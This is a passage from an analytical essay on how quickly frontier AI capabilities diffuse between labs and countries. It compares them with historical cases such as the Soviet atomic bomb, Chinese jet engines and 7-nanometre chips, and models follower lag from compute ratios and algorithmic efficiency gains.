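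The speed of copying also depends on the firm. Mansfield's *Industrial Innovation in Japan and the United States* finds that Japanese firms tended to develop new products and processes faster and more cheaply than American ones, but apparently only when they built on technology from outside the firm. Because firms differ in this ability to use outside technology, called absorptive capacity, some can copy much faster than their industry's average.

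A lead can be valuable even where duplication is quick. Managers rated lead time at 5.4 out of 7 as a way of protecting the advantage from a new product, compared with 4.3 for patents. Levin and colleagues found almost no relationship between how slow duplication was in an industry and how well lead time protected innovators there. A firm that is first can win customers and learn to produce more cheaply before its rivals arrive.

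### The wait before competitors entered

In *First-Mover Advantage and the Speed of Competitive Entry, 1887-1986*, Agarwal and Gort (2001) use market records to measure how long after the commercial introduction of each of 46 major new products competitors began to enter the market. The delay averaged almost 33 years around the start of the twentieth century and 3.4 years for products introduced between 1967 and 1986.

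A firm may know how to make a rival's product and still stay out of the market because too few people want to buy it, so the 33-year delay in 1900 doesn't show that firms needed that long to learn how. Agarwal and Gort attribute some of the later fall in this delay to the growth of markets, but most of it to easier transfer of knowledge and skills between firms, which reduced the first firm's cost advantage.

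Knowledge was already spreading between firms more and more easily, across many kinds of product, decades before the first large language models. Special features of AI may speed up diffusion further, but they probably don't fully explain why AI methods spread so quickly.

The 3.4-year figure is longer than the survey's 23 months for a major unpatented product, although both describe roughly the same era. The two are compatible because the managers surveyed estimated how long a capable firm would need to duplicate a product, while the 3.4 years also includes the time entrants took to decide that the market was worth entering.

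### Whether firms that trail innovate more

A lead could also shrink because followers try harder. The economist Jennifer Reinganum gave a reason in a 1983 model. Suppose a company earns $10 million a year from the best product on the market, and a better one would earn $14 million for whoever introduced it. The leader would gain $4 million a year by replacing its own product, while a challenger that now earns nothing would gain the full $14 million. In the model, no firm knows when its research will succeed, but spending more makes success likely to come sooner. The leader has less to gain from hurrying, so it spends less than the challenger.

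But the leader may lose its $10 million if the challenger succeeds first, so a leader that expects a rival to succeed soon also has a strong incentive to innovate first. Finding out which incentive is stronger requires data.

Much of the data comes from the hard disk drive industry, where products improved often and many firms competed. Lerner (1997), in *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race*, finds that firms trailing the leader innovated more, as Reinganum's model predicts. The pattern remained after he controlled for technological opportunity, limits on financing and the turnover of firms. It was weaker among firms that made drives for their own use, which fits the theory because these firms had fewer outside customers to win from the leader.

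Igami (2011), in *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*, also starts from the observation that established disk drive makers innovated more slowly than new entrants between 1981 and 1998. His model separates three possible causes: reluctance to compete with their own products, the wish to get in before rivals, and differences in the cost of innovating. *Competition Innovation and the Effect of Knowledge Accumulation* (2023) lists studies outside the disk drive industry, by Khanna and by Czarnitzki and Kraft, in which challengers were more likely to innovate than firms defending a position.

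That paper also describes a reason why leaders might stay ahead. Research adds to a firm's stock of knowledge and may also produce an immediate discovery, so past work makes later work more productive, although organisations also forget. *Strategic Innovation and Technology Adoption in an Evolving Industry* models a race across several generations of product and tests the model on disk drives from 1977 to 1997. It finds that small firms sold their own innovations when they pioneered a new generation or improved a young one. In mature generations they licensed them instead, and the leaders tended to stay in place.

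It is hard to say how much of the catch-up in disk drives came from trailing firms' stronger incentives. A trailing firm can copy what the leader has shown to work, while the leader has to find something new, so a similar pattern would appear even if both tried equally hard. The evidence for an incentive effect is weaker in AI, where Raman and colleagues found no sign that having a stronger rival is associated with a stronger next model. Reinganum's effect is a reasonable hypothesis about AI companies, but so far it has better support in disk drives.

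### AI beside earlier industries

AI lags are shorter in months than all of these industrial averages. But in an industry that replaces its products every few months, followers may copy quickly and still be a generation behind. The table therefore also gives each interval as a share of a product generation. For AI, a generation is the 29 months between OpenAI's release of GPT-4 in March 2023 and its release of GPT-5. The industrial studies do not report generation lengths, so the table uses an assumed length of five to ten years.

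| Case | What ends the interval | Months | Share of a generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, familiar tests | Follower matches the leader's score | 4 | 14% |
| AI, unfamiliar tasks | Follower matches the leader's ability | about 8 | 28% |
| Typical unpatented product (Levin and colleagues) | Duplicate affects the market | about 10 | 8–17% |
| Major unpatented product (Levin and colleagues) | Duplicate affects the market | about 23 | 19–38% |
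| Major products, 1967–86 (Agarwal and Gort) | Competitors begin to enter | 41 | 34–68% |
| Major products, around 1900 (Agarwal and Gort) | Competitors begin to enter | almost 400 | Several generations |

In the last column, the range for AI overlaps with the range for major industrial products and extends above the one for typical products, so the column does not show that AI is fast. The result also depends heavily on what counts as a generation. From o3 in April 2025 to GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026, OpenAI released a new highest-scoring model about every 2.7 months. If each of those releases counts as a generation, a follower four to eight months behind is between one and a half and three generations late. For industrial products, a two-year generation may be more realistic in parts of electronics, and duplicating a major product would then take 96% of a generation.

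The comparison in months is sounder, but the result depends on which industrial row one uses. Most new frontier models are modest improvements on the last one, so they are best compared with a typical product, at about 10 months. AI's four to eight months is faster, but not dramatically. Reasoning models are closer to a major innovation, which managers expected to take 23 months to copy. DeepSeek took 4.3 months, about a fifth as long. But GPT-4 was also a major advance, and it took 14 months for a Chinese model to surpass it.

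Two differences in measurement make AI methods seem to spread faster than they do. The survey counted a duplicate only if it affected the market, while an AI developer counts as having caught up once it matches a score. A manufacturer may also need a new factory, whereas an AI developer can often train its next model on chips it already has. Some of AI's advantage could come from reusable equipment, even if knowledge spreads no faster than it did between chemical companies.

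Mansfield's figures suggest that equipment is only part of the explanation. The firms he studied usually needed six to twelve months just to learn how a rival's new product worked. The best AI followers often have a comparable model of their own by then. Some of them never learn exactly what the leader did, so this is better evidence of how quickly followers catch up than of how quickly methods leak.

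These industrial figures describe the period up to the 1980s, before companies could exchange code and papers over the internet. Agarwal and Gort's interval fell almost tenfold in about 76 years, or by half every 23 years. If it had kept falling at that rate, it would be about nine months by 2026. This is a crude extrapolation from two averages, and competitors entering a market is not the same as developers matching a benchmark score. Still, nine months is close enough to the AI lag that AI methods could be spreading at a normal speed for a current technology. There is good evidence that AI developers catch up faster than manufacturers did in the 1980s, but far too little to say that they catch up faster than firms in other advanced industries do now.

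## How quickly earlier technologies crossed borders

Most of the firms in the industrial studies were American, so they could hire from one another and buy from the same suppliers. Rival countries share fewer workers and suppliers, and their governments often try to keep technology from each other. The speed at which earlier technologies crossed borders is therefore a better guide to how long one country can stay ahead of another in AI.

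As with AI, a country can use a technology without being able to build it, and the two abilities can arrive decades apart. For example, airlines fly jets in countries where nobody can make a jet engine.

### The atomic bomb

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945. The Soviet Union tested its own 49 months later, on 29 August 1949, helped greatly by information from the American project. On 11 August 1945, five days after the bombing of Hiroshima, the American government released the Smyth Report, an official account of how it had built the bomb. According to *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, Soviet engineers used the report as a primer and a checklist of problems to solve. Spies also sent the Soviet Union about 10,000 pages of technical material from the project.

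Two of the spies separately supplied the design of the American plutonium bomb, in which explosives compress a plutonium core until it sustains a chain reaction. The Soviet Union copied it for its first test. The design also helped with a shortage of high-quality uranium ore, since the Western allies had tried to corner the world's supply. A simpler bomb fires one piece of uranium-235 into another, but extracting enough uranium-235 from the Soviet Union's poorer ore would have been slow and expensive. That ore was good enough for making plutonium, which works only in the compression design.

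The historian David Holloway estimates that the Soviet Union could have built an atomic bomb by 1951 or 1952 without any intelligence from the West. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* takes this to mean that spying saved two to three years, which would be a third or more of the delay. The historian Michael Gordin doubts that spying saved any time, because Soviet scientists checked and rechecked everything the spies sent, though he accepts that it spared them a lot of uncertainty. Holloway's estimate is an informed guess, but it is more plausible than Gordin's view because checking a design is usually quicker than inventing one.

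Even with the stolen American design, the Soviet Union needed four years to build an atomic bomb. Most of the American project's work had gone into producing uranium-235 and plutonium, and any country that followed had to build its own plants to do the same. Soviet physicists had gone a long way towards working out the conditions for a chain reaction by 1941, and Holloway thinks they could use the stolen information well only because they were already so advanced.

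### Battleships, fighter aircraft and jet engines

Before the First World War, an industrial country could copy the most advanced weapon of the day within a few years. Britain commissioned *Dreadnought*, a battleship that made earlier ones obsolete, in December 1906. Germany commissioned its first equivalent, *Nassau*, 34 months later, in October 1909. Japan's navy still relied mostly on British-built warships in 1905. It bought foreign ships, tested them and improved on them, and by 1912–13 it had two battleships faster and larger than their British counterparts (Gilli and Gilli, *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, 2019).

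China has found it much harder to copy American fighter aircraft. The F-22 stealth fighter entered service in December 2005, and China's J-20 followed more than 11 years later, in 2017. In 2019 Gilli and Gilli still described China as struggling to match the American aircraft, although China had advantages that Germany had lacked, such as heavy foreign investment and the ability to steal designs over the internet.

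Gilli and Gilli attribute the difference to complexity. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. The F-4 Phantom of 1958 ran on 1,000 lines of code, and the F-35 of 2015 runs on 5.6 million. Each component can interfere with others, so the number of possible problems grows faster than the number of components. Five hundred components make about 125,000 possible pairs, and 300,000 make about 45 billion. Most pairs never interact, but engineers have to find the ones that do.

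On this account, complexity slows imitation in two ways. A country needs a very advanced industry before it can use a foreign design. Much of what the leader knows is also tacit and spread among thousands of engineers and workers, so a spy can't copy it from a computer.

Fighter engines are the clearest example of a technology that is hard to copy. Mauro Gilli told Gady (2019), in *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way*, that China had worked on them since the 1980s and had spent more than $20 billion on them in the previous decade. Its most advanced engines still exploded in ground tests, and its engineers didn't know why. A stolen design may be out of date or leave out how to make the materials. An impurity in the casting of a turbine blade, or a cooling hole of slightly the wrong width, can cause a disaster.

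Having an engine to take apart may not have helped much either. Hackaday's *80 Years From Invention, China Is Struggling With Jet Engines* (2020) reports that Chinese engineers may have based their WS-10 on an engine bought from the United States in the 1980s. Early versions fell well short of the Russian engine they were meant to match. Hackaday is a site for hobbyists, so this is weaker evidence than the rest.

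All of this describes the situation around 2019. The difficulty delayed China for more than three decades, but it has fitted its own engines to J-20s since about 2021.

Two cases are also too few to show that complexity is the cause. Germany in 1906 was one of the world's leading industrial economies, while China was still poor when it began work on stealth fighters in the 1990s, and that difference alone could explain China's longer delay. The Soviet Union is a better test because it allows a comparison of the same country in two periods. It kept up with foreign weapons in the first half of the twentieth century but, according to Gilli and Gilli, could no longer do so from the late 1970s. This fits their theory, though the Soviet economy had other problems by then.

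The theory may also apply to only a few weapons. The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019) accepts it for the most advanced systems but points out that much of the military technology that spreads between countries, such as cruise missiles, is considerably easier to master.

### Leading-edge chips

The Taiwanese company TSMC began mass-producing "7-nanometre" chips in the spring of 2018. (The name refers to a generation of manufacturing technology and no longer to the size of any part.) Samsung, in South Korea, announced about six months later, in October 2018, that it had started production. China was almost five years behind, measured by when phones with the chips went on sale. Apple started selling phones with a 7-nanometre chip from TSMC in September 2018, and Huawei's first phone with a comparable chip made in China, by the manufacturer SMIC, went on sale in August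 2023.

China's delay at this generation wasn't due to equipment alone. The most important machines in a chip factory use light to print circuit patterns onto silicon, and TSMC made its first 7-nanometre chips with an older type that Chinese factories could also buy. Samsung's main advantage over SMIC was probably its long experience making chips near the frontier.

Equipment matters more in later generations. Manufacturers now print the finest patterns with extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML, a Dutch company, sells machines that do this. ASML depends on specialised suppliers, such as the German company Zeiss for mirrors. The Dutch government has not allowed ASML to sell these machines to China, so China would have to reproduce much of this supply chain as well as the factory that uses the machines.

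### Races between superpowers

The philosopher Nick Bostrom collected several more cases in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). A table in chapter 5 shows when countries acquired six technologies: fission bombs, fusion bombs, satellite launch, human spaceflight, intercontinental missiles and missiles with several independently aimed warheads.

In some of these cases, the second country followed within a year. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite on 4 October 1957, and the United States launched one on 31 January 1958, four months later. The Soviet Union sent Yuri Gagarin into space on 12 April 1961, and the United States sent Alan Shepard on 5 May, 23 days later. The United States tested a hydrogen bomb in November 1952, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb that used fusion in August 1953, nine months later.

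As with AI benchmarks, these lags depend on what counts as a match. Gagarin orbited the Earth, but Shepard's flight was suborbital, and no American reached orbit until February 1962, ten months after Gagarin. The Soviet bomb of 1953 had a simpler design than the American one, and the Soviet Union did not test a true equivalent until November 1955, three years after the United States.

Bostrom chose these technologies as examples of strategically important races, so they are not a representative sample. In most cases, two superpowers were already spending heavily on the same goal when one reached it first. The table leaves out technologies that nobody else was pursuing, or that others tried and failed to copy. It shows how short the gap can be when both sides have been working for years, and it probably understates how long a typical follower takes to catch up.

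### When countries began to use new technologies

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) covers 15 technologies, from steamships and railways to mobile phones and the internet, in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention.

The records rarely show when a country first used something, so Comin and Hobijn inferred the date from how usage grew afterwards. In simplified form, their model is

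log of usage = a + b × year + c × ln(years since adoption)

The last term adds growth of c divided by the number of years since adoption, which is c/5 per year after five years and c/50 after fifty. Use therefore grows quickly at first and then more slowly. If use is still rising steeply in one country when it has levelled off in another, the first country probably started later.

The 2008 version of Comin and Hobijn's paper dates the invention of steamships and motor ships to 1788. It estimates that they were adopted in 1813 in the United States (a lag of 25 years), 1868 in Argentina (80 years), 1901 in Japan (113 years) and 1959 in Nigeria (171 years). The estimation method often fails. For 394 of the 1,278 combinations of country and technology, it placed adoption more than ten years before the invention, which is impossible. Comin and Hobijn based their results on the 836 estimates that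 were both plausible and precise. The mean lag in this version was 47 years, higher than the median of 35 because a few very slow cases raise the average.

The lag between a technology's invention and its adoption by countries has become much shorter. Comin and Hobijn found that when one technology was invented ten years later than another, countries adopted it 4.3 years faster. Lags shortened at almost the same rate before and after 1950, so the trend began long before computers. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, also find that countries' levels of use have converged three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925 as for older ones.

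*How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a World Intellectual Property Organization working paper by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, extends the data to 31 technologies in 139 countries. The average lag is 41 years. The table gives some of the paper's estimates.

| Technology | Invention date used | Average adoption lag |
|---|---|---|
| Spindles | 1779 | 117 years |
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 years |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 years |
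| Solar power | 1954 | 56 years |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 years |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 years |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 years |
| 3G mobile networks | 2001 | 7 years |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 years |

The fall in these numbers is real, but part of it comes from the method. The 4G data end in 2023, so no country could show a lag of more than 14 years, and countries that adopt it later will raise the average. Fink and colleagues also use different kinds of starting dates, counting 4G from its commercial launch in Norway but solar power from a laboratory cell and electric cars from a prototype. If they had counted solar power from the first commercially competitive panels, its lag would be far shorter.

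Countries can also adopt a technology early without using it heavily. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2018) finds that the lag between rich and poor countries in adopting technologies has shrunk, but the gap in how much they eventually use them has grown. Fink and colleagues estimate that developing economies use technologies about 53% as intensively as advanced ones, although this gap has disappeared for recent mobile networks.

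### Why broad technologies take decades to change economies

A country can adopt a technology long before it sees the benefits. Jeffrey Ding, a professor at George Washington University, studies general-purpose technologies, which can transform many industries but only once each has adapted to them. In *GPTs and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*, an interview with Schneider, he says they have often taken four or five decades to spread through society and have their full effect.

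Electricity is the standard example of slow adoption. Factories used to drive all their machines from one steam engine, through shafts and belts. To get the full benefit of electricity, they had to give each machine its own motor and change the layout of the building. They also needed power stations and a supply network, which took decades to build.

Ding concludes that national power depends more on how widely a country uses a new technology than on who invents it. In his account, Japan took a large share of the world market for consumer electronics and some chip components in the 1980s, but it fell behind the United States in using computers across its economy, partly because it trained too few software engineers. He acknowledges that economic policy also contributed to Japan's stagnation. Schneider suggests that AI could spread faster than electricity did, because venture capital and a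 national market already exist.

The Soviet Union was quick to develop some new technologies, building an atomic bomb four years after the United States and launching the first satellite, but its planned economy was slow to put computers to use.

Researchers have started to measure the spread of language models in the same way as that of older technologies. Occhini, Tanaka-Ishii and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy*, fitted a standard growth curve to language models, mobile phones, personal computers, broadband and electric cars:

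L(t) = A × exp(−B × exp(−C × t))

Here A is the ceiling, C sets the speed of growth and B moves the curve earlier or later. Occhini and colleagues found that the older technologies grew slowly at first and then accelerated, whereas language models grew rapidly from the beginning.

This is weaker evidence of rapid adoption than it seems. Occhini and colleagues count everyone who speaks a language for which an openly available conversational model exists, so the first English model adds all English speakers at once, even if none of them uses it. They also rescale time for each technology so that zero falls at the average date in its data, which makes B depend on which years the data cover. The data for language models start in 2020, and a later start can remove a slow early phase from the curve. Because of the rescaling, the results also can't be converted into a lag in years.

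### Second builder against second builder

The 45-year adoption lag and AI's lag of around six months measure different things, so they don't show that AI spreads 90 times as fast. The adoption lag runs from an invention to its use in an average country, with very poor countries included in the average, while the AI lag is how far the best follower is behind the leader in building the technology. For ships, Comin and Hobijn estimate an adoption lag of 25 years in the United States, even though the clock starts with an American patent. Under the AI measure, the leader's lag is always zero.

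Comparing countries that built the same thing is fairer. The table lists the cases above from shortest to longest delay, using the most lenient definition of a match.

| Technology | First builder | Follower | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States | Under 1 month |
| Satellite | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States | 4 months |
| 7-nanometre chips | Taiwan, 2018 | South Korea | About 6 months |
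| Frontier AI models | United States | China | 7 months on average |
| Hydrogen bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union | 9 months |
| Dreadnought battleship | Britain, 1906 | Germany | 34 months |
| Atomic bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union | 49 months |
| 7-nanometre phone chips | Taiwan, 2018 | China | 59 months |
| Stealth fighter (F-22) | United States, 2005 | China | Over 11 years |

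China's lag in AI is short by these standards, but similar to the lags in the closest Cold War races and between the two leading chip manufacturers. In all of these, the follower was already well advanced when the leader succeeded.

AI differs in how regularly the follower catches up. Most of the other rows describe a single event, and the lag between the same two superpowers varied from 23 days to more than four years. The AI figure is an average over many capability levels since 2023, with lags ranging from four to 14 months. That consistency is better evidence of a lasting pattern than a single short lag would be, although the record covers only a few years.

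### Information, equipment and practised skill

The cases differ in how much of the technology is information, which is easy to copy, and how much is equipment, supply chains and practised skill, which each country has to buy or build up. This difference does not explain every row of the table. The United States launched a satellite only four months after the Soviet Union, even though a rocket is mostly hardware and skill, because it already had rockets of its own. The share of information matters more when the follower starts from well behind, because it determines how much the follower can gain from the leader's work.

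The Soviet Union got most of the information it could have wanted about the atomic bomb but still needed four years to build one, mainly because it had to produce the plutonium. China had access to foreign hardware for fighter engines but still needed decades to acquire the skill to make its own. In chips, China is behind because it lacks both equipment and skill.

AI methods are much closer to pure information than any of these, since a follower can often try them on chips it already owns. But software isn't always easy to copy. The scholars Emily Goldman and Richard Andres, cited by Gilli and Gilli, argue that computer and software capabilities spread quickly because they need little capital or industry. Gilli and Gilli reply that software causes most of the delays and problems in advanced weapons.

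Mistakes are easier to recover from when training a model than when writing software for a fighter jet. A mistake in the jet's code can kill the pilot, and engineers may discover it only in flight. A developer whose training run goes wrong loses time and money but can measure the result and try again. Skill still matters, because large training runs are expensive to repeat. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* quotes the writer Gwern Branwen's warning that anyone copying such work should "never underestimate the amount of tweaking and special sauce it takes". AI methods therefore belong near the information end of the scale but not quite at it, and secrecy at AI companies can move them further from it.

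The ability to make AI chips spreads slowly, like the ability to make jet engines. Engineers in a country that is behind can read everything published about extreme ultraviolet lithography machines and still be years from building one. Such a country is likely to stay months behind in AI methods but years behind in chip manufacturing, as China appears to have done. Restrictions on chipmaking equipment will therefore probably work for longer than attempts to keep methods secret.

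The Soviet bomb suggests that leaked information can weaken controls on materials. The Western allies controlled the best uranium ore, but a stolen design let the Soviet Union use plutonium instead. A more efficient training method could likewise help a developer get by with fewer chips. But *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* argues that if progress comes mainly from making models larger with known techniques, stealing a method would gain followers little, because they lack hardware and money more than ideas.

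## How efficiency gains and computing power together set the delay

A follower that knows everything the leader knows can still finish months later if it has fewer chips. A six-month lag could therefore mean that methods take months to spread, or that they spread at once and the follower needs half a year to make up for its smaller computing budget. In the second case, the follower can catch up only by getting more chips or by inventing better methods than the leader's.

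### Two delays in one lag

Effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by efficiency, makes it possible to separate the two causes of the delay. Suppose the leader always has R times as much training compute as the follower, and both increase their compute by a factor of e^c each year. The leader's methods become more efficient by a factor of e^g each year, and the follower gets each method d years after the leader.

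Now suppose that the follower matches a level the leader reached L years ago. The follower's compute started R times smaller than the leader's and has grown by e^(cL) since. Its methods are the ones the leader had d years ago, so they are e^(g(L − d)) times as efficient as those the leader used to reach that level. The two models have the same effective compute, so

e^(cL) × e^(g(L − d)) / R = 1

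Taking logarithms and solving for L gives

L = (ln R + g·d) / (c + g)

This is a rough calculation, not a published model. It assumes that capability depends only on effective compute and that a better method helps large and small developers equally.

If a leader has five times the follower's compute, and compute grows fivefold and efficiency threefold each year, then ln R and c are both 1.61 and g is 1.10. If methods spread at once, the lag is 0.59 years, or about seven months. If they take six months to spread, the lag rises to about ten months. The increase is only about two and a half months because the follower's compute keeps growing in the meantime.

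The lag is a weighted average of two delays, one in compute and one in methods. If compute grows fivefold a year, a follower with a fifth of the leader's compute has as much as the leader had 12 months ago, so its compute delay is 12 months. Its method delay is d. The compute delay gets a weight of c/(c + g), here 59%, and the method delay gets the other 41%. The faster methods improve, the more the lag depends on how quickly they spread. If methods improve tenfold a year, the method delay gets 59% of the weight.

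### What a six-month lag implies

The formula also works backwards. Given an observed lag, it shows how long methods would have to take to spread:

d = (L × (c + g) − ln R) / g

If the lag is six months and the leader has twice the follower's compute, d is about seven months. The follower matches the leader's old model with slightly more compute than the leader used and slightly older methods. If the leader has five times the follower's compute, d is minus three months. After six months, the follower has 45% of the compute that the leader used for the old model, so it needs methods 2.2 times as efficient to match it. The leader's own methods have become only 1.7 times as efficient in that time, so the follower would need better methods than the leader has now.

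A negative d is more likely to come from a wrong input than from the follower having better methods than the leader. The follower may have more compute than R implies, or methods may improve faster than threefold a year. The follower may also have used a shortcut that the leader could not, such as training on the leader's outputs, or the benchmark may overstate the follower's ability. With the eight-month lag estimated from unfamiliar tests, d becomes plus two months.

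The next table keeps compute growth at fivefold a year and varies the rate at which methods improve.

| Yearly efficiency gain | Lag if R = 5 and methods spread at once | Lag if R = 5 and they take 6 months | Implied d for a 6-month lag, R = 2 | Implied d for a 6-month lag, R = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 8.4 months | 10.2 months | 7.9 months | −7.9 months |
| 3× | 7.1 months | 9.6 months | 7.2 months | −2.8 months |
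| 6× | 5.7 months | 8.8 months | 6.7 months | 0.6 months |
| 10× | 4.9 months | 8.5 months | 6.6 months | 1.8 months |
| 20× | 4.2 months | 8.1 months | 6.4 months | 2.8 months |

R, the ratio of the two projects' computing power, affects the delay here much more than the rate of progress does, and nobody outside the companies knows R precisely. *Why America Wins*, by the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes forecasts of AI development, estimates that in 2024 the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips and China about 15%, a ratio of five. Because the delay is between projects rather than countries, the shares held by individual companies are more relevant. The same paper puts OpenAI's share at 5–10% and DeepSeek's at barely 1%, a ratio of between five and ten.

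The ratio R would fall if China put most of its chips into one project. In a scenario from AI Futures Project, a Chinese national project has 10% of the world's compute and the leading American company has 15–20%, so R is between 1.5 and 2. If compute grows fivefold and efficiency threefold a year, the formula gives a lag of two to three months when methods spread immediately, and four to five and a half months when they take six months to spread. China is three to six months behind in the scenario, so a fivefold national advantage in chips is compatible with a short lag.

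For today's Chinese developers, R is probably closer to five or ten than to two. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 came out 8.4 months after GPT-5 and scored slightly higher on the Epoch index, with about an eleventh of GPT-5's estimated training compute. If methods improve threefold a year, they improve by a factor of only 2.2 in 8.4 months. If they improve tenfold a year, the factor is five. Better methods could account for the whole elevenfold difference only if they improved about 32-fold a year. GPT-5's training compute is a speculative estimate, but even if it is two or three times too high, threefold yearly improvement would be too slow to explain the difference.

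### How fast methods improve

The best-known estimate comes from the period before ChatGPT and its first successors. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) collected results on how well 231 models from 2012 to 2023 predicted ordinary text. They fitted a formula that relates a model's errors to its size and amount of training data, and allowed the effectiveness of both to increase each year. They estimated that the compute needed for a given accuracy halved about every eight months, a nearly threefold efficiency gain per year. The 95% interval for the halving time was 4.5 to 14.3 months, which corresponds to yearly gains of 6.3-fold to 1.8-fold.

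Training runs grew as methods improved, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement in AI models came from each. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to separate the two. They first combined 1,324 benchmark scores from 179 models into a single capability scale, using the approach behind the Epoch index. Within each of three generations of Meta's Llama models, they then compared models of different sizes trained in the same way to measure how much capability rose with compute. They credited the improvement that compute could not explain to better methods and data, an efficiency gain that averaged sixfold a year.

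The estimates behind that average differ widely. Calculations based on Llama 2 give a fourfold gain a year, while those based on Llama 3.1 give twentyfold. Extra compute improved the Llama 3.1 models less, so a calculation based on them attributes more of the industry's progress to better methods. Ho, Denain and colleagues distrusted the Llama 3.1 figure but had no good reason to exclude it. With statistical uncertainty included, the estimates range from no gain to fiftyfold.

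On their capability scale, a fivefold compute advantage adds about 0.27 units, a quarter of the distance between GPT-4 and GPT-5. The frontier advanced 0.55 units a year, so 0.27 units is about six months of progress, as in the table's row for a sixfold gain.

Estimates of catch-up progress, the yearly fall in the compute needed to match an existing capability, are higher still. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American AI safety organisation, estimated a 16-fold to 60-fold fall per year in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which covers models from 2023 to 2025. At each level of capability, the paper follows the models that set a new record for low training compute and measures how fast the record fell. The median across capability levels is 16-fold and the mean is 60-fold.

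*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* appeared on LessWrong, where a critic objected that its result depended on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3. The critic argued that both developers had used enormous amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so later models could easily beat theirs. The post's author reran the analysis without the two models. The median stayed at 16, the mean fell from 58 to 44, and the critic withdrew the claim.

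Other objections still hold. The estimates for single capability levels ranged from 1.2-fold to more than 19,000-fold a year, which suggests the method is unreliable. Later models may also do better on familiar benchmarks without being more capable, and reasoning models need less training compute partly because they use more compute for every answer. But the critic and the author disagreed less than it seemed. The critic predicted that the compute needed to match one DeepSeek model would fall about 13-fold in a year, while the author's overall estimate was 20-fold, with an 80% interval from two to 200.

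Epoch AI gives an extreme example of how an inefficient starting point distorts these rates. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the compute. Repeating that gain every month for a year would multiply efficiency by 5¹², or about 244 million.

The catch-up rate can be higher than the rate at which the leader's methods improve. Catch-up starts from the first model to show a capability, which is often inefficient, and later developers can use existing models to produce training data. Epoch AI notes that using this data can make a small model much cheaper to train without helping the developer of the largest model go further. The measured rate also includes the time methods took to reach the developer of the cheaper model. Using 60-fold as g in the formula and adding a separate method delay would therefore count that time twice.

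Some of the estimates may also be too high because Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues treated all developers at a given date as equally good. According to Epoch AI, the researcher Parker Whitfill objects that this assumption could bias the result in either direction, and that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), a more sceptical analysis whose author reports having no experience of training language models, estimates that improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018 add up to less than tenfold, or about 30% a year. That excludes the adoption of the Transformer, the network design that nearly all language models use.

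The post attributes much of the rest to better data and to engineering for particular chips. Dario Amodei has guessed that methods now improve about fourfold a year, which would compound to about 16,000-fold over seven years. The post suggests that he counts some gains twice. Suppose a company buys more chips and the share of their capacity it can use falls from 60% to 40%, until its engineers bring it back to 60%. The engineers would count this as a 1.5-fold improvement. An outsider would already count the gain as growth in compute, because the company has more chips and uses them as well as before.

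As a check, the post compares nanochat, a small model, with GPT-2, the 2019 OpenAI model whose performance it matches. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train and nanochat cost $73, a roughly 600-fold drop in seven years. The post attributes a factor of six to cheaper hardware, which leaves a factor of about 100 for everything else, or 1.9-fold a year. This is only one pair of small models, but the result is hard to reconcile with rates of tenfold or twentyfold a year.

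A range of threefold to tenfold a year seems reasonable for the leader's own progress, with a faster rate for followers who can build on existing models. The lower figure fits the older data on text prediction, and the higher one is Epoch AI's guess for all stages of training. Nothing published measures the later stages of training well, because developers rarely disclose how much compute they use for them.

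### Gains that only large models get

The estimate by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, extended over nine years, implies a total efficiency gain of 22,000-fold. They warned that they had never observed such a gain directly, and that some methods might save little compute in small models. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this by replacing the components of a small modern language model with older ones and measuring how much more compute it needed to predict text equally well.

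Most single changes raised efficiency by less than a factor of two. Combined with the switch to the Transformer, they raised it 7.9-fold at this small scale, although multiplying the separate gains would give 21.7-fold. Adding other researchers' estimates for better data and other changes still left the total below a hundredfold.

Two changes explained most of the remaining gap because their benefits grow with scale. The first was replacing the LSTM, an older design, with the Transformer. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate this advantage to 352-fold at 2023 computing budgets. The second was a better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training data, which improved efficiency 3.7-fold at those budgets. On a logarithmic scale, the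 two changes account for 88% of the total efficiency gain, which was 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year.

These numbers depend on a long extrapolation, from experiments on models with at most 29 million parameters to a 2023 budget of about 10²² FLOP. Epoch AI notes that the original version of the study extrapolated across five orders of magnitude. It adds that capabilities have recently improved without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data. The two changes still account for most of the gains when Gundlach and colleagues vary the difference in scaling between the two designs by 25% in either direction, but the exact multipliers are not robust.

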